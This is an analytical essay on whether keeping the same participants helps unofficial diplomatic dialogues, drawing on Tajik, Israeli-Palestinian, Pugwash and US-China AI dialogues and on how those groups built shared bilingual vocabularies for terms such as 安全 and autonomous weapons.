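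The participants also forgot, or stopped using, some of what they had learned. Rouhana saw signs at every meeting that they couldn't always apply earlier insights to new events, particularly when relations between the two peoples had been violent or hostile between meetings. At home they heard only one side's explanation of those events, and they often had to relearn things when they met again. The same thing happened in a later working group that met for more than three years. Participants in an AI dialogue that meets once a year may therefore spend part of each round relearning earlier lessons, even if all of them attend every time.

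Kelman argued that the workshops helped prepare the way for the 1993 Oslo Accords by training people who could negotiate, supplying ideas and making the political atmosphere more open. Rouhana saw no clear empirical evidence for this, even though he had helped run the continuing workshop and so had some reason to agree. Israel's government also had strategic reasons to talk, including the PLO's weakness after the Gulf War.

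Neither man's description shows what continuity itself contributed. The phrase "the same group" doesn't give a retention rate that could be compared with those of the AI dialogues. The purpose and political circumstances changed along with the format, so any difference from the earlier workshops has several possible causes. Kelman evidently thought the format worth keeping. According to the Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, the last working group ran from 2004 to 2013, and there were more than 70 workshops and group sessions over the years.

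### Sustained dialogue in Tajikistan

After working with many groups, Saunders divided his method, "sustained dialogue", into five consecutive stages, though he thought that a group could move backwards as well as forwards through them. The method's main test was the Inter-Tajik Dialogue, which began in March 1993 during Tajikistan's civil war.

| Stage | What participants do | What happened in the Inter-Tajik Dialogue |
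|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide whether to talk to the other side | Organisers sounded out more than 100 people |
| 2 | Air grievances and list problems | Three meetings from March to August 1993 |
| 3 | Examine one or two problems in depth | Discussion of how to start negotiations, up to January 1994 |
| 4 | Plan steps to get past the obstacles | First joint memorandum, March 1994 |
| 5 | Act outside the room | Members joined the official talks and later the reconciliation commission |

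Participants do not need to trust each other before joining this process. Slim (2005), in *The Sustained Dialogue Process in Tajikistan*, writes that trust develops as people analyse problems together over time, and that a group should have enough of it to agree on an agenda by the end of the second stage. Small joint successes then give participants reason to believe that the others are willing and able to help.

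A core of 10 to 15 Tajikistanis took part, some supporting the government and others the opposition. They generally came from the second or third level of authority, where people could explore ideas more freely, according to the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources. For three meetings they mostly argued about who had caused the war. Towards the end of the third, in August 1993, someone said that they needed to discuss how to start negotiations so that refugees could go home. The participants accepted this, but couldn't yet bring themselves to discuss what assurances each side would have to give the other.

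At the fourth meeting, in autumn 1993, the government's supporters asked who would negotiate for the opposition, which was scattered across several countries and had no common programme. In December, opposition leaders met in Tehran and adopted one, which two members of the dialogue signed. Opposition members brought it to the fifth meeting in January 1994, where the government's supporters questioned them about it for two days. The supporters left saying that they thought a basis for negotiation existed and that they would tell their government so. Within about a month, the government accepted the United Nations' invitation to talks.

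People asked a question at one meeting, and members of the same group came to the next with an answer. They could also judge whether the others had acted on what they heard. This is the best evidence that continuity achieved something separate meetings could not have. Three members of the dialogue, one from the government side and two from the opposition, then took part in the first official negotiations in April.

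It is less clear how much the dialogue affected the government's decision. A senior official later said that after six meetings, nobody could credibly argue that negotiations were impossible. But the sixth meeting took place in March, after the government had accepted the invitation. Saunders and colleagues do not mention six meetings, but report that the foreign minister at the time credited five with helping to persuade sceptics. In both accounts, the two sides' visible ability to work together mattered at least as much as any private trust. The government was also under sustained diplomatic pressure, and the war was becoming more costly.

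The match between the five stages and what happened is weaker evidence than it looks, because the moderators knew the stages and used them to guide the group. Saunders also co-chaired the American and Russian task force behind the dialogue, and Slim wrote for an institute that promotes the method. The outside team's three Americans and three Russians had worked together since 1981 in the Dartmouth Conference, a long-running unofficial dialogue between their countries. Some of the dialogue's results may therefore have come from the organisers knowing each other rather than from the Tajiks getting to know each other.

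The group had met 29 times by the end of 2000. Even then, it regularly went back to the second or third stage when events raised a new problem. This resembles the relearning that Rouhana described, though Saunders saw it as a normal way for an established group to respond to change.

### Mutual interest in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Participants in the longest-running AI dialogue say it has lasted because the subject matters to both the United States and China, whether or not the delegates have grown to trust each other. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, R. David Edelman said that the dialogue with Tsinghua University took place "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Both countries fear that AI could draw them into an unintended conflict, and that terrorists or criminals could use it to develop biological weapons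 or attack computer systems.

Edelman was talking about distrust between the two governments, so the remark doesn't contradict Xiao Qian's claim that the dialogue built trust among the experts. Edelman had taken part for about seven years, and after that long a person can trust a colleague without believing the colleague's government.

If shared interests hold the dialogue together, an organiser has less need to invite the same people back, because a newcomer who understands those interests should be able to take over a seat fairly quickly. The repeated-game example partly supports this. If a shared danger makes cooperation more valuable, raising R from 3 to 4 while T and P stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the pair can sustain cooperation even if each person returns only half the time. Strong shared interests can therefore partly replace continuity. But a delegate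 can't infer from them whether a particular newcomer can keep a secret, and a disclosure that would benefit both sides may still be too risky to make to a stranger.

Ryan Hass, who also took part for Brookings, described progress over the seven years as "very jagged". Several meetings might seem to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would become much more productive. Trust could produce this pattern if people held back until they knew each other well enough. Events outside the dialogue, such as a new technical danger or a sudden interest from one of the governments, could also produce it. Hass expected progress in official talks to come where both sides saw a shared vulnerability, which is closer to the second explanation.

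The Inter-Tajik Dialogue had a similar jump between its third and fourth meetings. Both causes were present, since the participants had had time to think and the war had given them a reason to. Whichever cause produced the jump, one unproductive round is a poor reason to replace a team, because productive rounds may follow several unproductive ones. That possibility doesn't justify keeping a team indefinitely, though.

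Hass called the one round of official AI talks under President Biden "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they could achieve. Better preparation might have fixed that without any increase in trust. Returning participants may often be useful simply because they know what the other side expects to discuss.

### Continuity or selection

People who join these dialogues are not typical of their countries. The organisers of the Tajik dialogue asked more than 100 people about their willingness to talk and tried to judge how well they could listen to opposing views, so they selected for the qualities the dialogue was supposed to develop. Slim thinks it is fair to criticise the method for working only with "the converted". Rouhana notes that many workshop participants had begun to see the enemy as human long before they came.

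Selection also happens between rounds, because people who find the talks pointless or unpleasant are probably less likely to come back. By the fifth round, the group may be franker because its members trust each other, or because the reticent ones have left. In either case, the people who remain can sincerely report that trust grew, and an observer looking only at them would reach the same conclusion.

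Some organisers have recruited less sympathetic people. In September 1991, John Marks's organisation, Search for Common Ground, invited right-wing Israelis as well as Arabs, Turks and Iranians to a three-day meeting in Rome. By Marks's account, a Lebanese participant put an arm around a hard-line Israeli general during a heated exchange, and by the end the participants had formed a working group with shared aims. Nearly six years later, the Lebanese participant was advising Yasser Arafat, one of the right-wing Israelis was advising Benjamin Netanyahu, and the two were friends in almost constant contact. So the process can reach beyond people who already agree, although everyone in Rome had agreed to come. The participants found shared aims within three days, which counts slightly against the need for many rounds. The lasting contact is better evidence for continuity, but Marks was describing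 a success of his own project.

A cleaner test would randomly assign suitable people to either a continuing group or one-off meetings, then compare them. Rouhana warns that senior participants would resent being experimental subjects, questionnaires would intrude on the discussion, and keeping records would threaten confidentiality. He suggests having students take part in simulated conflicts, or using less intrusive measures such as observing how much people from opposite sides socialise. Fisher and colleagues found that randomised trials remained rare. Studies of whether changes in attitude last gave contradictory results, and in some, the gains disappeared after people went home, especially if the conflict continued.

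AI dialogues could use a simpler comparison, between people who attended a round and people who missed it for reasons that have little to do with how much they trust the other side, such as illness or a late visa. If those who were absent can resume a frank conversation as easily as those who attended, missing one round does little damage. If they find it harder, that suggests continuity itself helps, because selection doesn't easily explain the difference. There would be few such cases in a group of 20, so an organiser would need to collect them over several years or combine several dialogues.

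Trust may also be the wrong thing to measure. Fisher and colleagues cite work by Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren on contact between members of religious groups in conflict. Contact did little to reduce prejudice, but the participants became more generous, and those in mixed classes discriminated less. A classroom is very different from a meeting of retired officials and AI researchers. Still, a delegate who keeps confidences and honestly describes their government's position is useful to the other side, even if neither side's view of the other's country has changed.

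## How a returning group builds a common vocabulary

Delegates who trust each other can still misunderstand each other if they use the same word in different senses. This is especially likely in AI talks because so many of the terms are new. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the Digital Economy participants who met in Suzhou in December 2023 noted that people defined AI terms differently in the United States and China, and sometimes used them inconsistently within a single language. They recommended that linguists and technical experts write an English–Chinese glossary and update it regularly. Their list of terms that needed attention included "generative AI" and "frontier AI."

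People may take years to notice such a misunderstanding, because each side hears a familiar word and carries on. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a US–China Track II series in about 2020. He recalled in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that the two sides had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons. They understood the difference only when both sides wrote down their definitions.

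### 安全: safety and security

In English, AI safety is roughly about systems that cause harm by failing or misbehaving, and AI security is about attacks and deliberate misuse. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, 安全 (*anquan*). If an American says that their side can discuss AI safety but not AI security, the Chinese team hears, in a word-for-word translation, that the Americans can discuss 安全 but not 安全. A good interpreter would add an explanation that the speaker didn't give. A Chinese offer to cooperate on 安全 could cover accidents, attacks or both, and the interpreter has to pick an English word.

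The Digital Economy participants agreed in Beijing in October 2025 that the two countries use "safety" differently and that 安全 does not correspond neatly to what Americans call "AI security", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. They wrote that Americans use "AI security" mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control. Yet later in the same agreement they proposed a dialogue on loss of control among leading companies and "AI safety experts". The boundary between "safety" and "security" is evidently unclear in English too, so a better translation of 安全 would solve only part of the problem.

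They recommended that the governments look for common ground on both concepts and start with compatible ways of testing models. This is probably the right order, because two laboratories can compare test results without first agreeing whether the test measures safety or security.

A fluent translation can also hide a term's ambiguity. Li Qiang, the military lawyer on the Tsinghua team, wrote *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual paper on the term "loss of control" published by the Tsinghua center CISS. In the English text, 安全 becomes "safety" in the name of a Chinese governance framework and "security" in a phrase about threats to peace. Both translations are natural, but someone who reads only the English can't tell that the Chinese word is the same.

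### Autonomy and intelligence

English and Chinese both have separate words for autonomy and intelligence, but the Brookings–Tsinghua teams could not agree on where to draw the line between them. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that this dispute remained after the teams had agreed on 25 other terms.

The Chinese experts define "intelligent weapons" in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) as weapons whose AI, sensors and automation let them make some decisions, find targets and attack them. This definition, drawn from 20 years of Chinese scholarship, starts from the technology in the weapon and allows for different degrees of autonomy. For the same entry in the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts instead used a 2008 definition from a US standards agency,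 which equates the intelligence of an unmanned system with its capacity for autonomy in a given context.

The two sides' entries on autonomous weapons differ in a way that matters more for arms control. The Americans use the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. This includes weapons that an operator can override. The Chinese experts quote their government's 2022 working paper, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

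- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns and extends its functions in ways that people cannot predict.

The Americans count an armed drone that chooses its own targets as an autonomous weapon, even if an operator can recall it. The Chinese government does not class such a drone as an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because someone can stop it. An American who heard a Chinese delegate support a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons might wrongly assume that the ban would cover this drone.

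### The Brookings–Tsinghua terminology group

Before the first rounds, and well before they published a glossary, the two teams sent each other memos on how they understood particular topics. Chris Meserole said at the Brookings webinar that the most useful memos were about the ways AI can fail. A side that believes the other is unaware of the dangers has a reason to cut corners to keep up, and the memos weakened that reason.

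The experts agreed to base the glossary on official and authoritative documents. The two sides reached "joint interpretation" on 25 of the terms they proposed, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024).

The teams agreed on 25 terms but did not write shared definitions for them. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that for the first six terms, they compared definitions that their governments' agencies had published. The glossary that the institutes published is two parallel glossaries, one by each side. "Agreed" therefore probably means that both sides thought a term worth defining and had discussed what it meant to the other side. The Chinese glossary has 26 numbered entries, close to the 25 agreed terms.

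This kind of consensus can leave much disagreement, as the entries on "meaningful human control" show. The Chinese experts call it a scholars' concept, not an official military term. They take it to mean that humans confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. The Americans quote a definition by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, which requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. An operator who pressed "confirm" at each stage without understanding the target would arguably meet the Chinese definition but would not meet the American one.

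Dong Ting, who joined the dialogue through this group, thought that learning why the two sides defined a term differently was as useful as agreeing on a definition. Comparing definitions also gave them something to discuss when talks on substance had become harder.

The Chinese side kept many of the same people. Eleven of the 14 people in its glossary group were already on the team list that the center published in April 2024, and one of them, Li, wrote the December 2025 paper on loss of control. Two of the other three, both professors at the National University of Defense Technology, may also have been on the team by then, because the April list left some members unnamed. Xiao Qian also described a pool of more than 20 experts who met on their own between rounds and contributed even when they could not attend. Some people who joined a later round would therefore have already known the terms.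 The American glossary does not name its contributors, so outsiders can't make the same count for that side.

The work has continued slowly. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added nine terms to their glossary that March and one more in January 2026. The January term was probably "loss of control", since Li had finished his paper on it about three weeks earlier. By June 2026 the two sides had held 14 rounds and each had released three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

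### The nuclear glossary of 2008

American and Chinese nuclear scientists had the same difficulty even though they had known each other much longer. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control had met for almost 20 years when they published the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*. In the preface they wrote that they had often interpreted terms differently, despite their long personal relationships and the help of bilingual members. This is strong evidence that a stable group has to work deliberately on a common vocabulary, because meeting regularly is not enough to produce one.

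The two groups decided in April 2006 that a glossary was feasible. Ming-Shih Lu, formerly of Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the five-member American team, and Tian Dongfeng of the China Academy of Engineering Physics chaired the ten-member Chinese team. The Chinese team drafted the first list of terms. The teams met in September 2006 and March 2007, exchanged many emails, had outside experts in both countries review the text, and settled the final version in November 2007. The work took 19 months, and the book came out in 2008.

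The English-Chinese glossary contains about 1,000 terms, far more than the AI glossaries, but for most of them the authors only had to match an English term with a Chinese one. They planned to define only about 100, according to the National Academies. When a term had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, they wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. They listed the different interpretations of terms that had more than one meaning within a single language, such as those that soldiers and diplomats use differently.

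The nuclear scientists went further than the AI teams by agreeing on common definitions where they could. Their job was easier because they could draw on international documents, official texts and existing technical dictionaries, while the AI teams were trying to define terms whose use was still changing.

Even so, the ambiguity of 安全 remains in the book's Chinese title, which translates "nuclear security" as 核安全, a term that can equally mean "nuclear safety". The Chinese catalogue entry lists the book under 安全技术, which would normally mean "safety technology".

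The National Academies say the project led to an official glossary, which the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom presented at a nuclear treaty conference in 2015. That would be a clear case of transfer, but the claim comes from one of the organisations that carried out the project. Xiao said the five governments' glossary had encouraged her team to attempt one for AI. She dated the glossary to 2022, so she may have known it from a later edition.

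### Experiments on shared reference

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people settle on a common name for something. They seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners and gave each student the same 12 abstract figures, cut from black paper. One student in each pair, the director, described the figures in order so that the other could arrange them in the same sequence. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

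Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first trial and 8 in the sixth. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". The partners helped produce these short names by asking questions, requesting more detail or accepting a description. A simple description followed by an "okay" was enough for 18% of the figures in the first trial and 84% in the last. An earlier experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

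People understand a conversation better when they can take part in it. In 1989, Clark and Michael Schober found that people who heard a whole conversation but could not take part understood it less well than the listeners whom the speaker was addressing.

In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) then tested what happens when a newcomer replaces one of the partners. The director did six trials with one partner, then six more with a second partner, who had spent the first six in one of four situations. Each situation had eight groups of three students.

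| Where the new partner had been | Words per figure, old partner's last trial | Words per figure, new partner's first trial | Seconds for new partner's first trial | Seconds for new partner's sixth trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 | 38 |
| In another room, watching the figures and listening by video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 | 47 |
| In the same room, listening without seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 | 49 |
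| Elsewhere, doing another task | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 | 40 |

The people beside the director and those watching by video had the same information, but those watching by video took almost twice as long on their first trial. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think speakers are less sure what an observer has taken in than what a participant has, even if the participant was silent. Hearing the conversation without seeing the figures did not help.

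But the newcomers caught up quickly, and by the sixth trial all four groups were working at about the same speed. Newcomers who started with no knowledge took 196 seconds on their first trial, compared with 304 for the partners they replaced, probably because the director had already practised. A group that loses a member therefore loses some of its shared vocabulary, but an experienced member can rebuild much of it with the newcomer if they have time to work together.

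After each trial, the experimenters checked the students' cards and told them about any mistakes, an advantage that diplomats lack. In an AI dialogue, two people can use "human control" for years without anyone checking whether they mean the same thing. The nearest equivalent to the cards may be the fictional incidents that Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist, and her Chinese colleagues wrote for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Differences in meaning are much easier to see when everyone has to say whether a human was in control of the same imaginary drone.

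### What a glossary leaves out

A newcomer or an official can learn from the two AI glossaries that the Chinese team regards "meaningful human control" as a scholars' phrase, but not which alternatives the teams rejected, how strongly anyone objected, or which wording everyone now avoids because it once caused an argument. They also can't interrupt to ask questions. The experiments suggest that sitting in on a round, even silently, would teach a newcomer more than a recording or a summary, though they used pictures of ice skaters and the results may not apply to arms control.

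Members can use the group's shorthand only with others who know it. At the Digital Economy dialogue's Washington round in 2024, most cross-national pairs included someone who had not been in Suzhou, where the group had discussed the need for a glossary. When so few pairs have met before, participants have to explain their terms in full again or risk being misunderstood.

A private vocabulary can also hide disagreement. Members may put "appropriate human control" in a joint text so they can move on, knowing that they have set their differences aside rather than resolved them. An official who reads the text may think the differences are resolved, and after enough rounds some members may think so too.

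Outsiders may also misread a term that the group has given an unusual meaning. The American glossary's entry on "existential risk" includes any event that would immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure unusable, even temporarily. Most people who write about existential risk reserve the term for human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. If the American team warned an official about an existential risk without defining it, the official could reasonably think the team meant human extinction when it meant a temporary loss of infrastructure. Before sending a text to either government, the members could ask a colleague who has never attended the dialogue to explain it back to them.

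## Returning participants in Cold War dialogues

American and Soviet citizens held unofficial talks on nuclear weapons and regional wars for more than thirty years. Their groups lasted far longer than any AI dialogue has so far, and members grew old, died, fell out of favour or rose to power while the talks went on.

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which Gardels sees as the forerunner of IDAIS, began in July 1957, when 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist and Pugwash participant, wanted a smaller group limited to the two superpowers, and ran the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group from 1964 to 1975. The Dartmouth Conference, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins started in 1960, included writers, academics, businesspeople and former officials. In 1981 the US National Academy of Sciences'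 Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) began talks with members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. CISAC later wrote the nuclear glossary with Chinese scientists.

| Channel | Stability | How new people entered | What reached governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | A small core and many one-time visitors | The leadership invited them, often on a participant's word; communist governments chose their own scientists | Private briefings, with the Soviet participants closer to power |
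| Study group | Small, with regular members from Pugwash | Doty and the Soviet Academy picked them | Arguments against missile defence |
| Dartmouth | Large conferences with changing casts; smaller, steadier task forces from 1981 | The organisers on each side invited them | Reports to officials, and later the Inter-Tajik Dialogue |
| CISAC | A standing committee with slow turnover | The two academies appointed them | Briefings from members who had often advised their governments |

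Some people belonged to several of these groups. Doty went from Pugwash to his own study group and then to CISAC. Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute that studied the United States, attended both Pugwash and Dartmouth. So when one channel closed, its members could keep meeting in another.

### Who came back to Pugwash

Pugwash had no formal members. A small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes the committee as a close-knit circle that discussed possible newcomers by letter, by phone and in private conversation. Anyone who had attended one conference counted as a "Pugwashite", but could not rely on being invited again. By 1967, about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

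*Participants in the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs meetings, 1957–2007* (Butcher, Milne and Vaughn, 2007) lists the meetings each person attended. In a convenience sample of surnames from A to Cos, roughly a sixth of the list, 14 of the 25 Americans who took part between 1957 and 1972 attended only one meeting in those years, compared with three of the 14 people listed under Russia. The Americans attended an average of 2.6 meetings and the Soviets 4.0. These figures include observers and staff, and the sample has only 14 Soviets, but the difference is large.

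The American side consisted of a few regulars and a changing group of visitors. Harrison Brown, a geochemist, attended 16 meetings, and Ruth Adams, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attended 12. Together they account for 42% of American attendances in the sample. Six of the 14 one-time visitors attended a meeting in the United States, as the physicist Hans Bethe did in Vermont in 1961. Another four attended one of the large conferences that Pugwash held every five years.

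In the Digital Economy dialogue, the American participants stay mostly the same while the Chinese team changes. Pugwash had the opposite pattern, so the Soviets could compare what a succession of Americans told them. But the regulars on both sides met often. The Soviet mathematician and physicist Nikolai Bogolyubov attended nine meetings, all of them with Brown. Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, attended ten, eight of them with Brown.

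Some people attended as observers or staff before becoming full participants. Adams did so for eight meetings before she was first listed as a full participant, in 1964. N. I. Bazanov did the same on the Soviet side for three meetings. They would have known the people and the arguments by the time they became full participants. The sample contains too few such cases to show whether this made them better participants.

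Others entered through specialist groups, which Pugwash added in the 1960s. Attendance at these could be much steadier than at the annual conferences. K. K. Babievski of the Soviet Union attended nine of the first 12 workshops on chemical warfare, held from 1974 to 1987, and Z. Binenfeld of Yugoslavia attended ten.

### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s, most people, including most Soviet officials, thought it obvious that a country should defend itself if it could. But some American scientists had come to think that ABMs would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe.

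They argued that defences speed up the arms race and make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. The cheapest response to the other side's defence is to build 200 more warheads. In a crisis, a side that has not been hit could get 800 of its 1,000 warheads through. But if the other side strikes first and destroys 700 of them, only 300 remain to strike back, and the defence stops 200 of those. The defence looks much more effective against what is left after a first strike than against a full attack, so each side has more reason to strike first.

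The Americans already had this argument when they came to Pugwash, and the conferences served to pass it on. Emanuel Adler's 1992 description of Pugwash as a "switchboard" fits this episode better than Barth's (2006) praise of the conferences for generating new ideas, which Kraft and Sachse quote.

Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defences at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the new head of the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical. His predecessor, Aleksandr Topchiev, had been close to two of the leading Western organisers but had died at the end of 1962, so the Americans had to start again with someone they knew less well.

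By late 1964 Millionshchikov had become much more sympathetic. In between, he had attended smaller meetings with Americans, including the first round of Doty's study group that June. Two American scientists who knew him before and after thought the meetings had caused the change. Their account is the best evidence that repeated contact changed an important person's mind, although both men had a motive to believe they had persuaded him.

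Repeated meetings probably helped because the idea that each side's safety depended on its ability to retaliate was unfamiliar to the Soviet participants. Soviet military planners still intended to strike first if they believed an attack was coming, so an argument about removing the temptation to strike first made little sense within their plans. An American article on the subject would also have been written with American interests in mind. In conversation, Ruina and his colleagues could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, hear the objections and return to them a few months later. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) confirms that the Americans had to work hard at this because the Soviet participants did not accept the idea at first.

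This persuasion took less than a year, which supports frequent meetings more than long membership. Years of continuity mattered later, because the Soviet leaders were not ready to act. In June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put much the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin, one of the two or three people who mattered most, rejected the idea that defending one's own people could be wrong.

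The scientists continued their discussions, and at a Pugwash conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defences while a Soviet military official spoke against them. Political leaders in Moscow learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's study group. The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. The treaty limited each country to two defended sites, which they cut to one in 1974, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

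The Soviet participants changed during these years. Bogolyubov and Anatoly Blagonravov, who had attended 16 meetings between them, both came for the last time in September 1964, while the argument was still new. The economist Vladimir Aboltin first came in 1965 and Arbatov in 1969. Artsimovich provided continuity by attending seven of the eight main conferences from September 1964 to September 1970 and sitting on the Continuing Committee from 1963. A handful of people who stayed may have been enough to maintain that continuity while others came and went.

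### Other explanations for the ABM Treaty

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Moscow archives, argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the scientists made a real difference to the Soviet decision. Millionshchikov and his colleagues could reach Brezhnev, Kosygin and the commission that dealt with arms control, directly or through senior figures at the Academy of Sciences. Soviet officials later used the scientists' reasoning in public and in private talks with the Americans. The timing is also consistent with Evangelista's argument.

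The evidence doesn't include a record of scientists making the case to the leaders and the leaders accepting it. Soviet secrecy could explain this gap, so it doesn't count heavily against Evangelista. But one of the documents Evangelista found most useful, a report Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972, needs careful handling. He wrote it four months after the treaty to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so he had a strong reason to describe the previous 15 years as a success.

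There are at least four other reasons why the Soviet leaders might have signed:

- **Technology.** Soviet missile defences had worked badly, and by the early 1970s the leaders' advisers may have concluded that a useful system was impossible. In that case the treaty cost them almost nothing.
- **Cost.** A national system would have been enormously expensive, and the other side could have defeated it by adding cheaper warheads.
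- **Official bargaining.** American officials explained the danger of missile defences before and during SALT. Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also settled difficult points through a private channel of their own.
- **Politics.** Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement of some kind because it would improve relations with Washington.

Of these explanations, pessimism about the technology most weakens the case for Pugwash. If all their advisers had given up on missile defence, the leaders could have signed the treaty without believing the American argument about stability, and repeated it only to please the Americans. Evangelista thought that some Soviet experts remained optimistic about the technology. If so, a wish for better relations would hardly have been enough to make the leaders give up missile defence, and the scientists' argument becomes much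 more important. The surviving evidence does not settle how optimistic the advisers were.

Soviet leaders also learned the argument against missile defences from McNamara, but this weakens the case for Pugwash's influence less than it seems to. Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro shows how little they trusted the argument from an American minister, whose country was then ahead in offensive missiles. They had more reason to listen to a vice-president of their own academy. Official bargaining does explain the treaty's terms, such as the number of sites, and nobody has shown that the two governments used Pugwash to exchange their plans or negotiating limits.

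Soviet scientists could also come to support limits on missile defences without Pugwash. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, never attended, but in July 1967 he wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept an American proposal for a joint halt to missile defences. His example suggests that someone in Moscow would have made the argument without Pugwash, though perhaps later and with less effect. Because Sakharov was unusually independent, it does not show that Millionshchikov would have changed his mind on his own.

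Cost and domestic opposition also moved the American side. In August 1969 the Senate approved Nixon's Safeguard missile defence only by the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. Some of the scientists who had argued with the Soviets testified against Safeguard. Nixon had good reason to trade away a programme he might not have been able to finish.

The evidence makes it likely that returning participants brought the argument to Soviet leaders sooner and that the leaders heard it from people they trusted. It doesn't show whether the leaders would have signed the ABM Treaty anyway. Gardels credits Pugwash with influence on that treaty and several other treaties, which is fair if "influence" means one cause among several. The ABM Treaty's direct effect on the arms race was smaller than its reputation suggests, since the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. The treaty mattered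 more as the first major bargain in a series.

### A back channel that needed a newcomer

Kubbig (1998) called the Pugwash scientists icebreakers in both the arms race and the Vietnam War, but also found clear limits to what the conferences could do. The Vietnam episode shows that returning participants were not always the most useful.

In June 1967 a small group connected with Pugwash met in Paris and worked out a formula for halting the escalation of the Vietnam War. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and a consultant to the US government, was among the Americans. The group chose two Frenchmen, Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, to take the idea to Ho Chi Minh in Hanoi. Marcovich was a Pugwash insider who had served on the Continuing Committee. Aubrac was an outsider whose name first appears on the list of numbered meetings in September 1968, but Ho was a family friend who had once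 stayed at his house.

McNamara persuaded President Johnson to let him supervise the effort. The contacts collapsed that October and the war went on. The insider's standing within Pugwash and the newcomer's friendship in Hanoi had opened a channel between the two governments, but were not enough to produce an agreement.

### Who was allowed to attend

The Soviet team's membership was stable partly because the state controlled who attended. According to Kraft and Sachse, governments in the Soviet bloc and China picked scientists whom they considered politically reliable, briefed them before conferences and questioned them afterwards. A Soviet scientist who came back year after year had therefore satisfied both foreign colleagues and the officials who approved the trip.

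In the early years the Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash to spread its proposals, and its delegates often repeated the official line. The government's control over them had loosened somewhat by the time missile defence came up, as the open disagreement of 1967 shows, but at least one regular Soviet participant appears to have worked for the KGB. Western scientists could not easily tell whether a Soviet colleague's change of tone was personal, authorised or both.

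Evangelista saw an advantage in this arrangement, which he called the "paradox of state strength". Because the Soviet state controlled its scientists tightly, they were close to the people who made decisions. Western participants could criticise their governments freely but often had trouble getting a hearing. An American who persuaded Millionshchikov had reached someone a step or two from the Politburo, while an American biologist persuaded by Millionshchikov probably had no similar access to US leaders.

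The Moscow conference of 1960 convinced officials in Washington and London that Pugwash could be useful, and they began to encourage advisers and defence specialists to attend. But in the early 1960s, according to Evangelista and colleagues, the State Department forbade advisers to the US arms control agency from pursuing bilateral talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices.

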